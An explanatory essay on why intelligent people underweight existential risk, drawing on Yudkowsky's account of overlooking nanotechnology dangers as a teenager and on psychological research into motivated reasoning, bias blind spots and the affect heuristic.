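# Why careful thinkers can go on neglecting existential risk

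## What it means to neglect an existential risk

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its future prospects. A person neglects such a risk by giving it less weight in their feelings, plans or actions than their own evidence and values call for. Intelligent, well-informed people can do this. One of the more detailed accounts of such neglect comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Yudkowsky, who prided himself on clear thinking, looked back in 2008 on how he had thought about technology as a teenager.

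In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a childhood in which he saw technology as the source of nearly all human progress. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed the automobile to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, a reply to the forecasts of famine and dwindling resources common in the 1960s and 1970s. He put the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards since the Dark Ages on one side, and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines on the other. He was suspicious of anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, and assumed they wanted applause or secretly hoped to regulate a technology out of existence.

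He had some evidence for this attitude. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful drugs. One commenter objected that the figures omit the quack medicines that nobody bothers to submit for approval. Another pointed out that an unsafe steam engine in 1800 might have killed a few dozen people at worst, so the historical record cannot reflect how destructive technology has since become. The second objection seems more serious, because a good record with smaller accidents is weak evidence about an accident that society could not survive.

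### The nanotechnology debate

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of machines molecule by molecule, including machines that copy themselves. In 1997 or 1998, by his later account, Yudkowsky joined an argument about whether it would give attackers an advantage over defenders. Fellow enthusiasts thought defence would be easy, and he thought they were being foolish. By the end of the argument he had noticed, for the first time, that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at stake. Until then he had assumed that individual lives might be lost but that the future itself could not be. He had overlooked the possibility of extinction rather than considering and dismissing it, having managed, he writes, "to never see it in the first place".

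His younger self wanted to know how he could have missed something so obvious. He decided that he must have been "too emotionally attached to the benefits" he expected from the technology and have "flinched away from the thought of human extinction".

This diagnosis changed surprisingly little in Yudkowsky's plans. He says he absorbed the new danger with "a minimum of propagated changes", and messages from the period support this. In November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, he had announced an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (The Singularity here means the arrival of minds smarter than human ones.) In January 1999, in *Re: Major Technologies*, he still wanted to hurry, but now because a fast route to AI was humanity's "primary hope of survival" against nanotechnology. He had found a threat to everything he cared about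 and had explained to himself why he had overlooked it, but he kept the same plan and gave it a new justification.

The story is one person's memory, and he wrote it down about ten years after the event. He also wrote it to teach a lesson, as part of *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a series that uses his own history to illustrate irrational belief. He admits that he doesn't really remember how he had failed to see the danger. The words "must have" in his diagnosis show that he inferred the flinch and did not notice it as it happened.

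Part of what is almost certainly the same debate survives in a mailing-list archive, and it supports the outline of his account better than the details. On 24 August 1997 Yudkowsky, aged seventeen, warned that nanotechnology in everyone's hands would "end in holocaust". Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, asked for hard calculations and said that people consistently overestimate the risk of huge disasters. On 25 August Yudkowsky, in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, quoted this exchange and answered that whatever can build a city can also destroy one. So the young Yudkowsky did argue that attack beats defence. But he remembered in 2008 having pointed out that diamond walls cannot withstand a nuclear weapon, whereas on 28 August 1997 Yudkowsky granted that a city with layered defences and a diamond shell might survive a nuclear attack. (Later in that message he decided that explosives would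 defeat any rigid shell.)

The timing is also unclear. In his message of 25 August, he already joked about listing ten ways to destroy all human life with existing technology. That is hard to reconcile with his first recognizing the danger at the end of the debate, or with his 2008 comment that he noticed engineered plagues only after nanotechnology. We can't tell from the archive whether he had seen the danger some weeks or months earlier than he remembered, or could joke about extinction before he took it in.

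There is better evidence that Yudkowsky's plan did not change. When he summed up his position in *NANO: Lessons learned*, on 3 September 1997, his first recommendation was that nanotechnology research should continue. He attached conditions, including that the first group to succeed should disable almost all nuclear weapons, and that it should develop evacuation capsules before announcing anything. The danger had changed some of his proposals but not his overall direction.

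### Existential risk, credence and expected loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its first careful definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would suffer) and probability. An existential risk has the widest scope and an intensity that rules out recovery. It would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover from it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made explicit that the harm must reach all or almost all future generations. Extinction would qualify, and so would a collapse of civilisation that people survive but never rebuild from.

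A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes credences as strengths of belief, as when someone is almost certain of being alive but only fairly confident of giving a good talk next month. Bostrom uses "the probability of an existential risk" to mean the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. A risk in this sense can be real even if the disaster later proves impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but the test still carried an existential risk for people who did not yet know that. Bostrom compares this to a cave that may contain a hungry lion and is unsafe to enter until one knows that it doesn't.

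Expected loss combines the probability of a disaster with its size. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

A 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people has an expected loss of 80 million lives. This is a probability-weighted average, since in this example either everyone dies or no one does. It lets us compare reducing the risk with other uses of the same money. For example, a measure that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation.

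An average American plausibly has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reaches this figure from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. The paper counts only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, which is why the risk to an average American is as high as 1%. The inputs are judgement calls, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, and the AI figure is the most speculative.

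None of this arithmetic includes people who are not yet born. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone destroys all later history. Bostrom calculates that if Earth can sustain a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

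Some philosophers reject multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes in this way, but Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting it creates serious problems of its own, such as contradictory judgements about lotteries with the same structure. The dispute affects the 80 million figure much less, because 1% is not a tiny probability in the relevant sense.

### Five steps at which a person can fail

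To respond to a danger, a person has to notice it, estimate its probability, grasp its size, feel it, and change their plans. People can fail at any of these five steps, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another.

Noticing an existential risk takes more than exposure to the relevant facts. Pournelle had written repeatedly that the rules change in space, where a carelessly sealed pressure suit is fatal. Yudkowsky read these warnings as a boy, but they didn't seem important because such things happened to minor characters. The computer scientist Bill Joy is a rough parallel. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he writes that he had always cared about the ethics of new technology, but became anxiously aware of the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology only in the autumn of 1998. He dates his unease to the day he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

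A probability estimate can be wrong even without bias, because the analysis behind it may contain a mistake. Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds a tiny risk, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is flawed. Suppose a study puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the study contains a crucial error, and the disaster would then have a probability of one in a thousand, the possibility of error alone contributes one in a million, a thousand times the study's own figure. After the debate, Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk were high. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a later forum post about his early views, quotes him giving humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". An optimistic estimate therefore doesn't explain what went wrong after he had noticed the danger.

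Someone can estimate an existential risk soundly and still fail to grasp how large the loss would be. People naturally picture extinction as a somewhat worse version of the worst event they know of. Bostrom observes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. Someone who imagines extinction as a larger world war therefore underestimates the loss even among people now alive, without counting later generations.

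People can also accept that a risk exists without feeling that it is real. Yudkowsky later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the possibility of fatal error had never been real to him. A commenter on his 2008 essay had learned about global warming at school and concluded that everyone might die. The commenter recalled that classmates who had sat through the same lessons believed in the problem but seemed to assume that everything would turn out all right. Calm on its own is weak evidence of neglect, though, because an engineer can add the proper safety margin to a bridge without dreading its collapse, and few people's values call for constant fear.

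Changing plans is the step that matters most to everyone else, and also the easiest to misjudge, because sometimes the old plan is still the best response to the new danger. If destructive nanotechnology was coming soon and advanced AI could prevent the worst, then hurrying towards AI made some sense. But it counts against the younger Yudkowsky that, by his own account, he never re-examined the conclusions he had reached before he saw the danger, and his mind "found reasons to keep them".

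### What does not count as neglect

Bostrom also used the word "neglect" in 2002, for the surprisingly small amount of systematic research on existential risk. He suggested that there was so little because many of the gravest risks came from technologies people had only begun to understand, and because the subject was speculative and cut across disciplines. He added that an aversion to thinking about a depressing topic might be part of the explanation. That aversion resembles Yudkowsky's flinch, but the other explanations don't involve anyone evading the subject. A field can have too few researchers even if no one gives the risk less weight than their evidence calls for.

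A reasoned low estimate is not neglect either. During the 1997 debate, Forste argued in *Goo prophylaxis* that crude self-copying machines would be easy to counter, that dangerous ones would take many engineers a long time to build, and that open research would probably keep pace with secret projects. He thought engineered plagues were a much nearer threat and might kill millions. Five days later, *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus* (1997) quoted Bostrom's opposing claim that, without a global defence, freely made nanomachines would soon end all life on Earth. The two men had read much the same arguments and weighed them differently. Forste may have had motives he didn't state, but he gave reasons that others could check and directed his concern to a danger he considered more likely.

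Shulman and Thornley note that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Someone who consistently holds that view can leave out Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives without neglecting anything, because neglect is judged by the person's own values. The 80 million still count, though, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the deaths of people alive today would by themselves justify much more government action than there is now. The charge of neglect better fits someone who claims to care greatly about future generations but ignores them when planning.

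Knowingly accepting a risk is the hardest case to tell apart from neglect. Hardly anyone wants the world to end. Yudkowsky (2006) remarked in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* that even reckless scientists and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue their goals. But a person can consider a risk and judge it worth taking, usually to avoid a worse one. One rough check is to ask what would change the decision. People who have accepted a risk can normally name a probability at which they would stop, while a risk people neglect could double without changing what they do. This check gives no clear answer for Yudkowsky in 1999. On his premises, a greater danger from nanotechnology was a reason to develop AI faster, so his haste would have looked the same to others whether or not he had weighed the risks of AI.

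## How a wish can steer reasoning, and whether intelligence protects

Yudkowsky says he held on to his old plans after he had seen the danger because he kept coming up with reasons for them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion steers a person's reasoning, usually without the person noticing. When the motive is to feel better about the future, it is called wishful thinking. Someone who hopes that a new technology will end poverty may find the arguments for its safety unusually convincing. Motivated reasoning can also favor a pessimistic conclusion, since a person who has spent ten years warning of a disaster has some reason to want the warnings to have been right.

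Most people know from small matters how a wish can steer reasoning. The forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who knows it is time for bed. The player thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, and that half an hour won't matter. Nobody else is there to persuade, so the player seems to be fooling only themselves.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

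The standard account of how a wish can steer reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes an accuracy goal, which is to reach the right answer whatever it turns out to be, from a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal use the memories, beliefs and rules of inference they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want. People often have both goals at once, as when a woman who finds a lump wants to know what it is and also wants it to be harmless.

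Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. They search their memory for supporting facts and principles, and sometimes combine these into a new theory. A student who wants to do well may remember past successes more readily than failures, and then work out why someone with their personality was always likely to succeed. The student feels objective, not realising that they have consulted only part of what they know and might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

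What people already know limits how far a wish can shift their beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got people to tell someone that a dull task had been very enjoyable. People ordinarily rated the task at about −0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5, while those who had praised it rated it at 1.35, which is higher but still much less favorable than what they had said. In *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (2016), Epley and Gilovich likewise reject the saying that people believe what they want to believe.

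If Kunda is right, wishes should influence reasoning most where the evidence is sparse and ambiguous, as it is for existential risks. There is no record of extinct civilisations to check forecasts against, so someone who wants a low estimate, or a high one, can find a respectable argument for it without distorting any facts.

### "Can I believe this?" and "must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes the bias as a difference in standards. People ask, in effect, whether they can believe a claim they like and whether they must believe one they dislike. They can usually believe the first, because almost any claim has some evidence for it, and avoid believing the second, because almost any body of evidence has a flaw. A person can therefore accept a reassuring report and reject an alarming one of the same quality, and have a sensible reason each time.

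*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) tested this with a logic puzzle. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could prove the rule false. The answer is E, which might have an odd number on its back, and 7, which might have a vowel. About 20% of people get it right, and most of the rest overlook the 7.

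The experimenters first gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, with questions chosen so that nearly everyone would score clearly high or clearly low. The students then learned of a supposed hypothesis that everyone with one of these temperaments dies early. To test it, they picked two of four cards to turn over. Each card stood for a person, and the cards were marked "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". Of the 24 students whose own temperament was supposed to be deadly, 11 (46%) chose correctly, compared with 2 (10%) of the 20 who were not under threat. The threatened students were much more likely to look for a person who had the dangerous temperament but lived to old age.

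The experiment was small, but the difference was large. The result also suggests why a self-critical person might not catch the bias, since the students who wanted to reject the rule reasoned better than the others. Similarly, someone can skilfully find real mistakes in a frightening forecast and take this as proof of their rigour, without ever having examined a comforting forecast as closely.

### Lying, motiveless bias and ordinary error

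Someone engaged in motivated reasoning, unlike a liar, believes what they say and would normally be willing to bet on it. They do without noticing what a barrister does deliberately when building a one-sided case for a client. The difference between lying and motivated reasoning matters for how we judge people who play down a danger, because an executive who privately expects a disaster and publicly denies it needs a different response from one who has sincerely talked themselves out of worrying.

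Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an idea one already has in mind, doesn't require any wish. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, discuss the common habit of testing an idea by looking at cases where it ought to hold. This is often sensible, but it can leave contrary cases unexamined. Kunda describes an experiment by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor in which people read a detailed account of someone's behaviour and judged several days later whether the person would suit a particular job. They recalled more extraverted behaviour if the job called for an extravert, and more introverted behaviour if it called for an introvert. They had no reason to prefer either answer, so the question alone had biased their search of memory.

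Ordinary errors, such as misreading a table, should fall on either side of the truth about equally often. Motivated errors tend towards the conclusion the person wants, so a pattern of errors is better evidence of motivation than any single error. The clearest definition is that a belief is motivated to the extent that the same person, with the same evidence and earlier beliefs but a different wish, would have reached a different conclusion. A motivated belief can still be true. We can almost never compare what a real person concluded with what they would have concluded under a different wish, and this causes most of the difficulties in the research.

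### Five places where a wish can act

A wish can influence reasoning before a person looks at any evidence, by determining which question they ask. Kunda thought motives might affect reasoning only in this way. People who want to be outgoing ask themselves "am I outgoing?" and then look mainly for evidence that they are, as people ordinarily do when testing any idea.

The way a question is framed can also decide the answer to a calculation. Suppose someone thinks a disaster requires six things to happen, and gives each a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of disaster is then 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or about 5%. Someone else thinks six things must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each of those the same 60% chance. Now the chance of survival is about 5%, so the chance of disaster is about 95%. Estimates of AI risk differ in this way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith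 multiplied six conditions for a catastrophe and reached about 5%, which he later raised, while the AI researcher Nate Soares listed conditions for success and put the risk above 90%. There is no sign that a wish led either of them to his framing, and they also disagree about the facts. But someone who dislikes one of these answers can switch to the other list and get a more welcome answer without making an arithmetic mistake.

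People also tend to choose information that supports what they already think. In 2009 the psychologist William Hart and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in which people could pick information that supported their existing views or behaviour, or information that challenged them. The odds ratio was 1.92, which means people picked the supporting kind roughly 66 times in every 100. The preference was weaker among people who did not hold their view with conviction, and it reversed when the challenging information would help people with something they were trying to do. That exception is encouraging for doctors and engineers, who need bad news to do their jobs, but less so for existential risk, because most people can't do much about the danger and so have little practical use for bad news about it.

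Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied such choices about gun control and affirmative action in two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student saw a board with 16 hidden arguments, labelled only by source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, and could open eight. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed, because they would have to explain the issue to other students. Even so, the third of students who knew most about politics took 70–75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. For example, the knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control typically opened six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

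These students may have been defending an opinion rather than seeking comfort, and the two motives don't always favour the same information. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* describes an experiment in which people who faced a suggested threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information. They may have done so even when it contradicted their earlier beliefs. The experimenters call this conclusion tentative, but a health threat is more like existential risk than party politics is.

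Once people have the evidence in front of them, they judge it unequally. In another part of their experiments, Taber and Lodge had students rate four arguments for a policy and four against it, and told them to set their feelings aside. Students with strong opinions or a lot of political knowledge gave higher ratings to the arguments they agreed with. They also spent four to seven seconds (25–50%) longer on each argument they disagreed with. When students in the later experiment wrote down their thoughts, their answers showed that they had used the extra time to find fault. Opposing arguments had prompted more thoughts than friendly ones, and nearly all of the additional thoughts were criticisms.

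We know the average size of this effect better than that of most others. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, that compared how people evaluated the same information when it suited their politics and when it didn't. The average correlation between political fit and a favourable evaluation was 0.245, a moderate effect, and it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). If one person sees the welcome version of a study and another sees the unwelcome version, the first will rate it higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

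The evidence on memory is weaker. Kunda cites experiments in which people who had just been told that brushing their teeth or drinking coffee was bad for them reported having done it less often recently. They may have searched their memories selectively, or they may have guessed their past behavior from their new opinion of it. Some reaction-time results are harder to explain as guesses. People who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to produce memories of being introverted and slower to produce memories of the opposite. But people sometimes remember an irritating counterargument very well.

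Finally, a person has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of their experiments. Participants believed they were testing themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency by putting saliva on a paper strip and watching for it to turn green. The experimenters told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited a lot longer before they accepted the result.

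Ditto and Lopez found something similar when they asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a series of cards with unflattering facts on them. People who disliked the student soon made up their minds, while people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something better. In the same way, someone who reads an alarming report on a technology can keep looking until they find a rebuttal, when they might have stopped after a reassuring report.

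### How small biases add up

None of these effects is enormous, but Seth Herd, a former cognitive neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment, argues that they matter because they compound. Someone who chooses evidence a little selectively, judges it a little unfairly and remembers it a little unevenly ends up much further from the truth than any one of these biases alone would take them.

Suppose the evidence warrants a credence of 20% in some disaster. In odds this is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. Suppose also that the wish for good news divides the odds by 1.15 at each of the five stages (framing, selecting, judging, remembering and stopping):

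0.25 ÷ 1.15<sup>5</sup> = 0.25 ÷ 2.01 ≈ 0.124

0.124 ÷ 1.124 ≈ 0.11

The person ends up with a credence of about 11% instead of 20%. Bias at a single stage would have lowered it only to 18%, a change nobody would notice. The same five biases would turn a warranted 1% into about 0.5%. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the number of deaths the person expects falls from 80 million to about 40 million.

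The figure of 1.15 is only an illustration, and the multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who never opens an opposing article can't judge it harshly, so multiplying the two effects counts some of the bias twice. The stages could also reinforce each other, if one-sided reading makes the remaining opposing arguments look weaker than they are. Herd estimates that a very careful thinker might turn a warranted 50% into 58%, and a typical person might turn it into 86%. These are very rough guesses that include the biases people absorb from those they respect and allow roughly for overlap. No one has measured the total.

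### Whether intelligence helps

Some psychologists have suspected that clever people are less likely to catch these mistakes in themselves, because they are better at finding arguments. Taber and Lodge's results seem to support this, since the students who knew the most about politics were the most biased in choosing and judging arguments. But they measured political knowledge, not intelligence, and many of their comparisons rest on groups of about 20 students. It's also possible that the less knowledgeable students were no fairer by temperament but couldn't think of objections.

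The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether reasoning ability makes things worse. They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy (skill with numbers) and then a table of results from a made-up experiment. In one version the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

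The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. This is easy to miss because the biggest number, 223, makes the cream look effective. More numerate people were more likely to get the right answer. Kahan and colleagues then gave other participants the same numbers, presented as figures on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Participants did better when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, by about 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and about 25 among the less numerate. Kahan's interpretation was that people accept the obvious answer when they like it, and that only the numerate can find a reason to reject it when they don't. He called this motivated numeracy.

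Later attempts to repeat the finding have largely failed. Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021 and did not find that bias increased with numeracy. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. We should probably drop the claim that cleverer people deceive themselves more.

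Little evidence suggests that ability cures the bias, though. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence by whether they liked the conclusion. Wanting to be accurate doesn't always help either. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on stereotypes and first impressions. But wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better method and recognise that it is better. In one case, people who had to justify their predictions did worse than others because they thought harder about irrelevant information and gave it weight.

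Intelligent people don't seem to be better at noticing their own bias. Psychologists call the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself the "bias blind spot". Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, treats it as well established that good reasoners are no better than poor ones at assessing their own vulnerability to bias. Ditto and colleagues suggest that the blind spot may be why each political side thinks the other is the biased one. Someone who looks for a motive in their own thinking and finds none therefore has little evidence that there isn't one.

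Overall, ability seems neither to reliably worsen motivated reasoning nor to protect against it. This conclusion is tentative for existential risk, because nearly all of the evidence concerns American party politics, where people have a side to defend and friends who share it. Someone thinking alone about an unfamiliar danger may have weaker social motives and stronger emotional ones. Herd thinks that a commitment to truth gives some resistance, to the extent that a person enjoys finding out they were wrong, though it is usually more pleasant to find out one was right.

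### Telling a motive from a prior belief

Much of this evidence has a serious weakness. People who start with different beliefs should judge the same evidence differently, even if none of them cares what the answer is. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this point about climate change research in 2019, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have made it about political reasoning in general.

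A small calculation shows how this happens. Ann and Ben read a study which reports that a technology is dangerous. Before reading it, Ann's credence that the technology is dangerous was 80% and Ben's was 20%. They both think that the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. They also agree that a sound study gets the answer right 90% of the time, and that a worthless one is no better than a coin toss. Ann should expect a sound study to report danger with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For Ben the figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A worthless study would report danger half the time. Bayes' rule then gives each reader's credence that this study is sound:

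Ann: 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%

Ben: 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

Ben has no stake in the matter and is right to trust the study less than Ann does, but an experimenter who asked them both to rate it would record what looks like bias. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), a reply by Ditto and colleagues to Jonathan Baron and John Jost, lists this problem among the criticisms of the Ditto team's meta-analysis. The saliva test has the same problem. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so it is reasonable for them to recheck a strip that seems to show a dangerous deficiency.

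Differing prior beliefs don't easily explain why balanced evidence would push people further apart. In the example, a second study of the same kind that reported no danger would exactly cancel the first, returning Ann and Ben to 80% and 20%. But Taber and Lodge found that their most knowledgeable students moved further apart after reading equal numbers of arguments on each side. On affirmative action, these students' opinions became about 27% more extreme. A more elaborate model might still account for this without a motive, and Taber and Lodge acknowledge that several earlier researchers had looked for the same effect and failed to find it. Wishful thinking could also have influenced Ben's prior belief. If he reached his 20% that way years ago, his present reasoning can be faultless and still carry the old bias forward.

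To separate a motive from a prior belief, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. The simplest way is to let chance decide what people want. Dawson and colleagues came close to this by randomly choosing which temperament the students were told was deadly. Doubt probably doesn't fully explain their result. The threatened students may have doubted the rule because they felt healthy, and doubt alone may have made them look for counterexamples, but in earlier experiments people who merely suspected that a rule was false improved only modestly. Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues reported a purer version in 2026. They gave people a sham personality test, told them they matched the character of a randomly chosen country, and found small but reliable effects on how they judged misinformation. Experiments with electric shocks rely on the same idea, since the experimenter decides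 which outcome will hurt.

Another method is to measure beliefs and wishes separately, as Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto did in *Of Preferences and Priors* (2024). They asked people what they expected to be true and what they would prefer to be true, and found that preferences affected how people rated a study's methods even after accounting for their expectations.

One clever experimental design tests whether people trust a source more when they like its message. The experimenter asks someone to estimate a quantity, such as the number of serious accidents with nuclear weapons, by choosing a figure that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then tells them that the true number is lower. They know that the source either always tells the truth or always lies, but not which. By their own estimate, a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to send this message,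 so it is no evidence about the source, whatever they believed beforehand. If they now trust the source more because the news is good, their prior beliefs can't be the reason. Economists have run this procedure on politically charged questions, and people tended to trust messages more when they wanted them to be true.

There is fairly good evidence that wishes affect reasoning directly, although the effect is probably smaller than the older experiments suggested. It is much harder to tell whether a wish affected a particular person's reasoning. The young Yudkowsky's hopes for technology could have made him suspicious of people who warned about its risks. But he also knew of earlier warnings that had proved wrong, which could have made someone without those hopes just as suspicious.

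## Emotional attachment to expected benefits

Yudkowsky's first explanation for how he had missed the danger of nanotechnology was that he had been too attached to its benefits. Attachment to benefits is an emotional investment in a hoped-for good that lowers a person's estimate of the dangers that come with it. A patient who longs to walk again may accept a 5% chance of dying in surgery and still believe that the chance is 5%. She is attached in this sense only if her longing persuades her that the chance is lower, say 2%.

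Attachment can distort a person's judgement about one subject without affecting it on others. As a teenager, Yudkowsky was reluctant to learn to drive because cars looked unsafe, yet he overlooked dangers to humanity's future, which he cared about more than his own life.

### What people become attached to

People may be attached to expected benefits partly because they enjoy imagining them. Someone who pictures a world without disease enjoys the thought now. Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or dread people feel now about something they expect later. Believing that there is a serious chance of extinction immediately spoils the pleasure. But people can feel vivid hope and fear at once. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), an essay about how technology might destroy humanity, the scientist Michael Nielsen asks readers to imagine an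 end to hunger and ageing, and forms of experience far richer than ours.

People can also like a technology, as some like rockets or steam trains, without hoping for anything in particular from it. Researchers have studied this kind of liking more than the others, and most of the evidence below on risks and benefits concerns it.

A research problem can be a pleasure in itself. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works. Scientists absorbed in such a problem leave the question of danger until after the interesting work, whether they have an accurate idea of the danger or none at all.

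Finally, people build an identity on their work. Nielsen, who worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015, calls science "a core part of my identity" and says that doubting its value was sometimes gut-wrenching. The young Yudkowsky defined himself partly by whom he opposed, and any retreat from full speed ahead felt to him like joining the advocates of regulation. This kind of attachment could outlast the hopes that started it, since a researcher who no longer expects much from a technology may still hate to think that their career has made the world more dangerous.

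### The affect heuristic

Risks and benefits tend to rise together in the world. Very useful activities can be safe or dangerous, but societies seldom tolerate one that is both dangerous and useless. People, however, usually see more beneficial things as less risky. They tend to see vaccines and antibiotics as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as risky and not very beneficial.

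Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain this by a mental shortcut they call the affect heuristic ("affect" is psychologists' word for feeling). When someone thinks of nuclear power, the images that come to mind already carry good or bad feelings. When asked how risky nuclear power is, the person consults the overall feeling, because that is much easier than recalling and weighing accident rates. They consult the same feeling when asked how beneficial nuclear power is. A good feeling therefore leads them to judge the risk low and the benefit high, and a bad feeling does the opposite.

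Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked an activity judged its risks low and its benefits high, and that people who disliked it did the reverse. This pattern could also have arisen without emotion, if people subtracted the risks from the benefits and based both judgments on the net figure.

To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. They gave half the students about five seconds per rating. Time pressure should weaken the pattern if it came from careful subtraction, and strengthen it if it came from feeling. For each item, the experimenters calculated the correlation between the risk and benefit ratings, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The average was −0.12 for students who took their time and −0.37 for those who were hurried. For alcoholic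 drinks, the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71.

This is suggestive, but the sample was small and the pressure was mild (the hurried students spent only about a fifth less time on their ratings). When the experimenters instead calculated the correlation within each student's ratings, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

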